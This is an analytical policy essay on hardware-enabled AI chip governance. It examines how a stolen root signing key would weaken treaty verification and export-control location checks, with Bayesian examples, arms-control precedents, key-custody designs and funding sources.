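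The on-chip layer would give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but the paper concludes that it faces "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges". The same chip has to do the AI work and check it, so better security can mean a slower chip or a later release. The inspecting state may also distrust the chip's manufacturer, and nobody can repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture. The paper calculates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, which gives a rough idea of the cost of starting again. The paper classes flexHEG as a network tap because its guarantee processor is a separate device. Using a separate device would avoid some of these problems, but the processor would still need signing keys, and somebody would have to certify them.

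No international agreement in force appears to rely on AI chips to show that its members are complying. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that international proposals of this kind were still at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage". Three months later, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals. Four include on-chip verification, four include kill switches, and seven include on-site inspectors. So there is no record of how a stolen key affects a treaty of this kind, and the best available evidence comes from simple probability and the history of other treaties.

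### How much reassurance would a stolen key remove?

Suppose one state thinks there is a 5% chance that another is secretly breaking a limit on training runs, and then receives a clean report from the other state's chips. A complying state produces a clean report 99% of the time, and a cheating state does so 5% of the time. These numbers are invented to show how much depends on the key.

Bayes' rule gives the new level of suspicion:

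odds of cheating after a clean report = odds before × (chance of a clean report if cheating ÷ chance of a clean report if complying)

The odds before the report are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 0.05 ÷ 0.99 gives odds of about 0.0027, so suspicion falls from 5% to about 0.3%.

If the other state has stolen the certifying root key, it can forge clean reports whenever it likes. A clean report is then equally likely whether or not the state is cheating, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and suspicion goes back to 5%.

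A second verification layer would recover much of the loss. Suppose inspectors with power meters find nothing wrong 95% of the time if the state is complying and 30% of the time if it is cheating. If they find nothing wrong, multiplying the original odds of cheating by 0.30 ÷ 0.95 lowers suspicion to about 1.6%. This weaker layer alone provides about 70% of the reduction that the chip report gave.

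| Evidence | Suspicion if the result is clean | Suspicion if the result is a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chip report, key secure | 0.3% | 83% |
| Chip report, key stolen | 5% | 5% |
| Second layer alone | 1.6% | 42% |
| Both layers, key secure, same result from each | 0.08% | 99% |

The right-hand column shows a less obvious harm from losing the key. An honest state fails one chip report in 100 but one inspection in 20, so relying on inspections produces five times as many false alarms. Each false alarm leaves suspicion at 42%, which is too high to ignore but doesn't prove a violation. Without chip reports, a treaty would probably survive a quiet year quite well but have more trouble with an ambiguous finding.

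Inspectors who miss a hidden site once are likely to miss it again for the same reason, so repeating the inspections would reduce suspicion less than independent tests would. If the rounds were independent, three clean ones would bring suspicion below 0.2%, lower than a single chip report would.

The two layers also have to be independent. If the same root key certified both the AI chips and the network taps, stealing that key would defeat both. Power meters and human inspectors are better backups in this respect because they can work without any key the chipmaker holds.

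Real inspections might not be as good as the example assumes. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could work together on one large training run. A state that spread its cheating across such sites might have well over a 30% chance of escaping notice. Sales records would only partly narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide to a particular company.

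### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example assumes that the suspected state has the key, but often nobody will know who took it. If there is a 10% chance that the suspected state has it, a clean chip report still lowers suspicion to 0.8%, compared with 2.7% if the chance is 50%. Evidence that a criminal gang took the key for money could therefore preserve much of the reports' value, at least until the gang sold the key to a government.

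Evidence that the suspected state stole the key would have the opposite effect, and would also raise the 5% starting point, because a government that steals a verification key probably intends to use it. If this evidence raised suspicion to 20%, a clean inspection would lower it only to about 7%, which is still above the original 5%.

A theft also casts doubt on reports the other side has already accepted. If chips report every three months and the theft could have happened at any time in the past two years, eight reports are in question. Estonia could rely on time stamps for its old signatures, but a time stamp on a chip report would prove only when someone signed it, not that the key was still secret at the time. New keys would make future reports trustworthy but would not show what happened during those two years. Power records and inspectors' notes from the period would be far more useful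 for establishing that, if the verifiers had kept them. Any model a state had secretly trained in that time would still exist after the keys were replaced.

Failed reports would also lose their value. Someone with the certifying root key could create a fake device, give it the identity of another state's chip, and have it report a violation. Without the theft, a failed report in the example would justify 83% suspicion. After the theft, the accused state could plausibly say that someone had framed it, whether or not it was guilty.

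The key's rightful holder would also come under suspicion. If an American company held the root key, Beijing might wonder whether Washington had used the key itself and then claimed it was stolen. In 2025, Chinese officials already suspected that Nvidia's chips had back doors. American officials would meanwhile worry about forged Chinese reports. One theft could therefore reduce trust on both sides, even if a third party was responsible.

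States may fear having their chips disabled more than they fear being cheated. In Ansari's view, the main objection to remote disabling is political, because many states would refuse to give a rival that much leverage over their computing. A promise to use the keys only for reports might not reassure a government whose economy depends on the chips, since a rival with the firmware-signing root key might still find a way to shut them down.

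Aarne and Petrie describe an especially bad version of this for ruleset agreements. A state secretly finds a way to free its own chips from the rules, then refuses to sign any further updates. Everyone else's chips either stay bound by the old rules or stop working when the current update expires. The flexHEG designers acknowledge that even the possibility of this could make such an agreement unacceptable to important states. They expect verification agreements to be more stable, because a state that catches another cheating can drop the rules immediately, without first having to break the locks on its own chips.

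In a simple model of two rival blocs, each values winning an AI race at about 1.5 times the existing balance of power, and the first to cheat has at most a 75% chance of winning. Even a 10% risk that the race ends in catastrophe could be enough to keep both in the agreement. A stolen root key would weaken this result, because a bloc that could forge reports would hide its cheating for longer, build a bigger lead, and perhaps expect a better than 75% chance of winning.

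Being able to respond immediately is also dangerous when the evidence is wrong. Under a verification agreement, a state that mistakenly believes its rival has forged reports can restart the race the same day. A ruleset agreement would at least slow that state down.

### How states have treated doubtful compliance

Arms control specialists distinguish monitoring, the collection of data, from verification, which the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* defines as a political judgement about whether a state is complying. A stolen key damages monitoring. Governments still have to judge compliance, but with less evidence, so their general view of the other state is likely to count for more.

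A theft can quickly undo years of technical progress in a verification system that depends on a secret. Such systems are an exception to the claim in SIPRI's *The politics of verification* that "a technical problem once solved is never unsolved", which was reasonable for satellites and seismometers. The claim is part of the paper's argument that the most serious problems in verification are political.

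Ikle (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection deters a state only if it also expects to lose more than it gains. The possible consequences he considered were world opinion, the injured state's political reaction, military steps to restore the position the injured state would have had without the agreement, and measures that go further. Restoring that position may be much harder with AI than with missiles. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that some arms control agreements rest partly on parity and mutual vulnerability, whereas an AI race could end in a lasting monopoly. Governments that believe this will be less willing to wait while engineers work out what happened to a key.

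A ten-year dispute over a Soviet radar suggests that states can be more patient than this. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory. NIPP's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2021), a set of case studies from an American think tank, dates the dispute from 1983 to 1993. Washington told Moscow it would sign no new agreements on strategic weapons or missile defence until the Soviet Union verifiably corrected the violation, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. Moscow eventually agreed to demolish the radar, and the United States remained in the treaty until 2002.

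American satellites could watch the Soviet Union take down a radar, but a state that has copied a key can't prove it has deleted every copy. The only fix the other side could verify is a new root key, which may require new chips if the copied key is the firmware-signing root.

Some politicians drew a broader conclusion from Soviet violations. Senator Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, complained in the 1980s that the debate was getting lost in legal and technical details, when the real issue was the state of American forces after two decades of arms control. Opponents of chip governance could similarly use one key compromise as evidence against the whole policy. Reagan administration officials argued that verification that left room for ambiguity would undermine arms control. One school of legal scholars is less alarmed. It argues that most breaches come from unclear wording and similar problems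 rather than deliberate cheating, and that talks usually work better than punishment. A key compromise could fit both accounts, since the state that used the key was certainly cheating but the state that lost it may only have been careless.

UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) examined disputes under three treaties between Washington and Moscow, including the ABM Treaty. It found that resolving them often depended more on politics than on technical questions, and above all on whether the parties still saw arms control as a way to protect their security. On this view, two states that want an AI agreement could probably keep it going after a root key compromise, while a state that already regretted signing might welcome the compromise as an excuse to leave.

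The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, another of UNIDIR's three cases, shows how hard it can be to identify a pretext. The United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. American officials had also complained that the treaty did not restrict China, so the violation may have been a sufficient reason to leave but was not the only one.

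Arms control treaties usually let a member withdraw after giving notice, so a state rarely needs a legal pretext to leave. A pretext mainly helps it avoid blame from allies and its own public. A key compromise would be an unusually good pretext because the breach would be real, few people could assess how serious it was, and the other side could not prove its innocence. A state that refused offers of extra inspections, a new root key and a temporary halt would look as if it wanted to leave anyway, although it might also have honest reasons to keep inspectors away from military computers.

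### Sharing control of the keys

Under joint custody, no government or company could use a root key alone. In the basic flexHEG scheme, the chips would accept new firmware only if every state in a small group of major states had signed it, so a thief would have to steal a key from each of them. Requiring each new chip to have a certificate from both sides could protect the certifying root key in the same way.

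The objection is that keyholders can block a repair by refusing to sign it. If any k of n keyholders can approve an update, a thief needs k keys, but n − k + 1 refusals are enough to stop a fix. If all five of five keyholders must sign, a thief needs five keys, but one refusal blocks a repair. If any three of the five can approve, a thief needs only three keys, but blocking a repair takes three refusals. Each additional signature required forces a thief to get one more key but reduces the number of refusals needed to block a repair by one, and after a compromise one of the keyholders may be the suspect.

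Aarne and Petrie try to limit the damage by letting a majority extend the life of the current firmware when the states cannot agree on a replacement. That would keep data centres running, but if the current firmware contains the flaw, the flaw would stay in use too. A group of states could also secretly sign an extension for its own chips while everyone else moved to stricter rules. The flexHEG designers suggest storing each state's signing key in a guarantee processor that numbers every signature, though this would protect the keys with the same kind of hardware the keys are supposed to control.

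No prototype of shared control over training runs exists, and Ansari rates the idea as speculative. Open questions include how to manage the keys and what to do when one signatory does not respond. Joint custody seems better suited to the certifying root key, because a refusal to sign would hold up new chips but leave existing ones working. A lower signing threshold is probably safer for firmware, which may need urgent repairs.

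### Open designs and separate roots

An open design would let every party look for back doors before anyone built the chips. Secrecy would add little protection, since the states most able to attack the design would be treaty members and would know how it worked. Aarne and Petrie suggest two open-source designs, Caliptra and OpenTitan, as possible starting points.

Experts can still miss a weakness in a published design. The flexHEG designers mention long-standing speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, an American standard for generating random numbers. They expect physical defences such as enclosures to be harder to check than software or chip logic, and think suspicious states might insist on designing these defences jointly from the start.

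The parties would also have to confirm that the factory had followed the design. Aarne and Petrie propose detailed testing of a random sample, perhaps one device in 1,000. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With 100, the chance would be under 10%. Sampling would therefore be a good defence against sabotage of a whole generation, but it could easily miss a few altered devices, which might be enough to steal a powerful model but not to train one. Neither sampling nor an open design would reveal that someone had copied a root key.

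Separate roots would deal with that more directly. Each side would supply its own guarantee processor, with its own keys, and every device would contain both. If the two processors' outputs did not match, the device would lock. Someone who stole one side's certifying root key could not forge a complete report, because the other side's signature would be missing. Aarne and Petrie think this might raise the cost of the security hardware from about 5% to 10% of a chip's price, which they consider affordable.

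The two processors would have to do the same job on the same chip. If each side certified only its own chips, it could forge their reports, which the treaty is meant to prevent. But with two processors in one device, either side could lock the other's chips by making the outputs disagree, which would bring back the fear of remote disabling, now on both sides. The parties would still need an enclosure they both trusted to protect the circuit that compares the outputs, and smaller countries would have to trust the two blocs not to collude. If the processors were used only for reports, a mismatch could lead to an inspection instead of a lock, which would remove much of the danger.

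### Agreeing in advance what happens after a compromise

A treaty could specify what its members must do if someone steals a root key. One possible model is the series of responses to ambiguous findings in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The parties would first ask for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts, and then investigate particular sites or organisations more closely. If that did not settle the matter, they could allow more intrusive checks, pause some computing clusters, or impose partial penalties.

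If a key were stolen, the clause could also require the keyholder to notify the others within days and identify which past reports were in doubt. Inspections could start automatically while engineers replaced the root. With automatic steps, governments would not have to negotiate in the middle of a crisis. It would also be harder for a state to use the compromise as a pretext for leaving, because it would have to explain why it had not followed the steps. Protecting keyholders that report promptly from penalties would also help, since the threat of penalties would give them a reason to keep quiet, as DigiNotar did.

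A pause would work even if nobody trusted any of the keys. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if a treaty gathered all AI chips into monitored facilities, the operator could cut the power to a whole facility from a single point, and inspectors could confirm that it was off. But a pause would be very expensive, and a state might falsely announce a compromise to make its rival stop work. The clause should therefore require proof, such as a message signed with the stolen key, before a pause begins. A victim that had found an intruder in its systems but no copy of the key could not provide such proof, so weaker evidence should still be enough to start inspections.

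Detailed clauses can also become outdated. Canfil (2026) argues in *Convergent Flexibility* that efforts to remove ambiguity from international law can make it harder to apply to new technologies. A clause written around today's certificates and fuses might not cover whatever replaces them, and a government looking for a way out could exploit the gap. It would be safer to set the deadlines for notification and inspection in the treaty and leave the technical definition of a compromise to the expert commission, which could update it.

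The more basic difficulty is that the fallback is inspection, and avoiding intrusive inspection is one of the main reasons to use chips. States want enough openness to catch cheating without exposing their own secrets, and privacy-preserving chip reports are an attempt to avoid that trade-off. A government that would never have accepted routine inspections of its data centres might sign a treaty that allowed them only in an emergency, then refuse to admit inspectors when one came. Occasional inspections from the start would show early on whether both sides were willing to honour the inspection clause, and would give inspectors a record of normal operations to compare with what they found after a key was stolen.

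## Who would pay for the next generation of governed chips

Inspections could replace the checks on a compromised generation of chips for a while, but chip-based checks would return only if someone paid to build them into the next generation. Nvidia and its rivals will design new AI chips about every two years anyway. Each design can carry a new root key, because cloud customers already rely on attestation and factories already write keys into the fuses. Someone would still have to choose to pay extra for adding the governance functions, testing them against determined attackers and guarding the keys. Building a better successor doesn't require replacing the chips already installed, which is a separate expense.

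### What the governance functions would add

The cheapest function is a location check that uses a key already in the chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that a software-only version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer attributes a larger estimate to the same institute, for 100 to 500 new servers near the world's main data centres at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The difference may depend on how many servers the operator could rent instead of buying; a demonstration on H100 chips ran on Google's existing cloud.

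Both estimates are tiny compared with the price of the chips. If exporters had a million chips to check, $12.5 million a year would come to $12.50 per chip, and each chip costs around $30,000. But these are a think tank's projections for a system that nobody has run at scale against owners who want to cheat. CSET has more recently called the cost "non-trivial", which suggests that the early figures may be too low.

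The government's own costs would also be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the version approved in committee would need ten more Commerce Department employees, at about $240,000 each a year, or $12 million between 2026 and 2031. This estimate is a poor guide to what chipmakers would spend, because advanced chips already need an export licence and the budget office's rules do not treat a new licence condition as a mandate on private companies. The office did count as a mandate a duty on some unlicensed companies to answer Commerce's questions. It expected this duty to cost less than $214 million a year, which is the legal threshold for a large mandate, and the real cost is probably far lower.

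Dedicated security hardware would be much more expensive. Aarne and Petrie estimate that flexHEG would cost about 5% of a chip's price, which is $1,500 for a $30,000 chip, or $1.5 billion for a million of them. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) described a prototype in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* costing under $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor, but they didn't intend it to meet all their security requirements. They were also unsure how much computing power per dollar a secure version would sacrifice, and that loss could cost buyers more than the added parts.

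Security testing and key custody, the two expenses that would matter most after a theft, seem to have no good public cost estimates. Custody is probably cheaper, since chipmakers already guard root keys and would mainly need more keyholders and separate sites. Testing is harder to budget for because it has no natural end, since testers who find no flaws can't be sure whether the chip is secure or they didn't look hard enough.

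### Why some of the money has to come first

According to Transformer, IAPS estimated that Nvidia might need only six months to introduce location checks because the necessary key is already in the processors. Major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years. CNAS estimated that adequate hardware security would take 18 months to four years, and the flexHEG designers expected their research and development to take several years. These are all forecasts, and nobody has completed any of the projects.

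If a chipmaker started a three-year redesign on the day it discovered that a key had been stolen, the new functions would not arrive until the generation after next. But a software check could be running again within months of the manufacturer replacing the root key. Funders of anything that needs new silicon therefore have to commit money before they know whether a key will leak.

### Who has paid so far

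Philanthropists have paid for much of the early research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants. The donors chose the grants in the second half of 2024, so the recipients probably spent much of the money in 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was to provide $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, $1 million, and the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. The largest shares were about $1.3 million for the company Earendil, for two projects on security layers and standards, and $1.2 million for Amodo Design. Four American universities were to share about $1 million.

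Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* was open until June 2025, and Longview expected to award between $2 million and $10 million. It preferred designs that engineers could add to existing chips, which would avoid the wait for new silicon. It also wanted to pay people to attack current chips, and was particularly interested in flaws that manufacturers could fix only in the next generation. Its list of open problems included how to store the keys that sign chip licences.

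If Longview awarded what it expected, the two programmes would total $6.1 million to $14.1 million, about the price of 200 to 470 H100s. That is enough for prototypes and some serious testing, but far too little to put a new security block into a commercial AI chip.

Government money is available for related work. ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, has a programme called *Scaling Trust*, with nearly £50 million to help AI agents deal with each other securely. The programme includes work on "new roots of trust anchored in the physical world", which might produce something useful for governed chips, but most of it is about other things. The programme's director, Alex Obadia, co-founded Flashbots, the company that began a project on tamper-resistant hardware after the recent attacks on secure processors. In the United States, CNAS proposed in 2024 that DARPA, the Pentagon's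 research agency, and NIST, the federal standards institute, help fund the riskier research alongside chipmakers' own efforts.

Private investors have put in a comparable amount. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) reports that Lucid, a company of fifteen people, closed a $13 million seed round on 4 November 2026. Lucid sells hardware-signed evidence of where an AI model ran. Its investors are betting that customers or regulators will demand this evidence, but the round doesn't show that many customers are paying for it yet.

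### Chipmakers and the fear of lost sales

Chipmakers could pay for governance functions more easily than anyone else, but they also have the most obvious reason not to. In a letter to Congress, ITI (2025), a trade association for technology companies, warned that the Chip Security Act would let Chinese competitors market their chips as "tracking-free". If a root key were stolen, those competitors could add that nobody knew who controlled the key to American chips. Foreign customers might still buy American chips because they are faster, as ITI's letter recognised, but a chipmaker would be reluctant to advertise a function that had just been compromised.

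The chipmaker would still have to repair attestation for its cloud customers, but it could leave the location check or licence out of the next product. Outsiders might see that the new generation was secure and assume that chip governance had recovered, even though the chipmaker had kept only the attestation its customers wanted.

To give chipmakers a financial reason to invest in governance, CNAS suggested that the Commerce Department define a set of security and governance features and exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions. Commerce had already asked for ideas of this kind in October 2023. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in a single quarter, and protecting even 1% of those sales would be worth $46 million, several times the annual bill for location servers.

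A root key compromise would presumably force Commerce to suspend the exemption for the affected chips. The chipmaker would then lose sales until it had a credible repair, which would give it good reason to pay for one quickly, but also to hide the theft. An exemption would therefore need to require chipmakers to report thefts, with penalties larger than the sales they could protect by keeping quiet.

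### Buyers who want proof and buyers who don't

Buyers would pay for governed chips through the price and would also have to accept more risk. John Villasenor, a professor at UCLA, told Marketplace (2025), an American business news programme, that many potential purchasers would "rightly" be uncomfortable with the surveillance involved in location tracking. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the software could not read customers' data or monitor their work, and that companies would notify the government only after confirming that someone had diverted a chip.

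That should reassure buyers about a location check, but much less about an offline licence. If chips stop without valid permission, a thief's sabotage or a regulator's rushed revocation could shut down a buyer's whole data centre. After one such incident, buyers might demand a discount or a promise of compensation before accepting licensed chips again.

The flexHEG designers proposed a partial answer in 2024. Owners could always return a chip to one permanently approved version of its firmware, which would enforce only a basic rule such as a limit on cluster size. This would prevent anyone from using later updates to impose ever stricter rules. But any flaw in that version would also be permanent, and a cheating owner could deliberately reinstall that version, much as owners of AMD's Milan processors can install an old release.

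Some buyers want proof of where their chips are. A European company that has promised to process data within the EU could show its customers a signed location report instead of a contract clause. These buyers would probably help pay for a repair after a compromise, but they are unlikely to smuggle chips. If governance became an optional extra, the buyers regulators worry about most would choose chips without it.

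### What Congress can require without paying for it

Congress could settle who pays by making the functions compulsory. Companies would then bear most of the cost, and the Treasury would spend little. The budget office's estimated $12 million for Commerce would still depend on annual appropriations. A future Congress that had lost interest after a breach could refuse to provide the two or three million dollars a year, leaving the law in place with almost nobody to enforce it.

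The act's lead sponsors have not promised perfection. In March 2026 they asked the Commerce Secretary to begin implementing some of its provisions early, in a letter acknowledging that "no tool is foolproof" (Office of Sen. Cotton, 2026). They could repeat that after a theft without contradicting themselves. The bill as introduced (reproduced by Congress.wiki) would have required Commerce to estimate the cost of defeating the stronger mechanisms at scale. An honest estimate would help Congress decide whether a later breach was an exception or a sign that the whole design was too cheap to break.

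Lawmakers' willingness to pay may depend more on policy towards China than on chip security. In 2025 Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, told Transformer that location checks make sense only while the US government cares about restricting China's access, and that this concern "may not exist for much longer". The December 2026 defence bill suggests that Congress still cares. If that changed, funding could end even if no root key had been compromised.

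### Why a theft might dry up the money

If a root key were stolen, funders would see that an expensive set of protections could fail all at once. A rational funder would ignore money already spent and look only at what the next dollar could achieve. That dollar would look less useful after a theft, which would be evidence that the chipmaker couldn't protect a key. Philanthropists could easily move their grants elsewhere. Longview's funding call, for example, covered sensors that measure power use or heat, which it suggested could back up checks on the chip. Funding for AI verification might therefore hold up while funding for governed chips fell.

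A real key theft from a chip governance scheme would also give opponents a much better example than the Clipper chip, which they cite now. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that support for Clipper in the Clinton administration and Congress "evaporated" because of the danger of deliberately weakening security. That example is weaker because fear of lost exports probably mattered more, and nobody ever stole Clipper's keys.

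Liability might worry chipmakers even more. RSA's owner spent tens of millions of dollars helping SecurID customers, even though their tokens cost very little to replace. If a stolen key or an emergency revocation stopped an AI data centre's chips, its owner could claim for lost computing time. The manufacturer would blame the government for requiring the function, and the government would blame the manufacturer for losing the key. Until a law or contract settled who was responsible, a cautious chipmaker would avoid any function that could stop a customer's work.

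### Why a theft might release it

A public theft would also make the threat easier to explain. Longview wanted tests whose results would convince "non-technical observers", and few things would convince them better than a forged report signed with a genuine root key. A research funder that had expected flaws could treat the theft as a reason to pay for better key custody and more testing. Governments might be slower to pay, since they took twelve years to raise the IAEA's safeguards budget after Iraq.

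An existing mandate would be more reliable, because companies that could not export chips without a working check would have to pay for a replacement or stop exporting, unless Commerce granted a waiver. This would be true whether or not they believed in chip governance. But the first checks under the defence bill would probably not be due until about December 2027. A theft before then could persuade companies and officials to delay, whereas one a few years later would affect firms that had already hired staff and built their sales around compliance.

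By then there would also be an industry that made money from the checks. Six technology-tracking firms endorsed the Chip Security Act in June 2026, according to the OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026), an AI-generated summary. Four months earlier, ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) had urged Congress to pass the bill and make location verification "a core element" of export controls. GeoComply sells location verification. The companies may be right that the technology works, and they know more about it than most lawmakers, but the law would create customers for them.

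That interest would survive a breach and might even grow. A firm whose own product had not failed could offer it as the remedy, and would lobby against a return to inspections alone. But if the stolen key belonged to the chipmaker, many of these firms would have nothing to sell until the chipmaker repaired its root certificate, since their evidence may depend on that certificate too.

The case for more money seems stronger if a mandate is already in force, because companies that would prefer to spend nothing no longer can. Without a mandate, the most likely result is that chipmakers repair attestation for their cloud customers, philanthropists fund a few more studies, and nobody pays to put governance functions into production chips.

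### Requiring a result or a technology

The protection a mandate gives depends on its wording. The House bill of May 2025 required chips to be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the act, pointed out that this prescribed no particular method. But it did require a particular function, so visiting a data centre to count the chips might not have been enough. The committee's version of March 2026, which Rehman quotes, instead required a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". That is a performance requirement, which specifies the result and lets companies reach it in different ways, including audits.

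Suppose a rule instead required every exported chip to answer location signals with a key certified by its manufacturer. If someone stole the certifying root key, the chips would still answer and exporters could claim compliance, but the answers would prove very little. If Commerce refused to accept them, exports would stop until the repair was ready, and chipmakers would have a strong argument for repeal. Under a performance requirement, the compromised check would no longer count as reliable, but exporters could use audits until it was repaired, so the law would probably survive.

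A stolen root key could end the use of governed chips even if the policy survives. A company that had switched to audits could keep using them, and a performance requirement, which leaves the method of compliance open, would give it no reason to pay for a new generation of chip-based checks. A technology mandate is more fragile, but while it lasts, someone has to fund the technology. The flexible wording that protects the policy from a stolen key therefore also makes it easier to abandon hardware-enabled mechanisms quietly.

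A standard that required companies to detect a diverted chip within a few days could reduce this problem, because companies would struggle to meet it with periodic audits. CSET expects signals to become cheaper than physical inspections as the number of chips grows, so large exporters would have a financial reason to return to signals. Congress or Commerce could let companies use audits for a fixed period after a compromise, perhaps a year, and then restore the full standard.

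Read literally, the March text could also stop Commerce from requiring a better defence developed after a breach, because it called for techniques that were "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". Judging feasibility when a company applies for its export licence would be safer.

If Commerce chose location signals alone after the testing period that CSET recommends, its rule would have much of the fragility of a technology mandate, though Commerce could reverse a regulation faster than Congress could amend a law. Keeping a second method approved and in occasional use would cost more in years without a compromise, but if a key were stolen, exporters could call on trained inspectors that same week.
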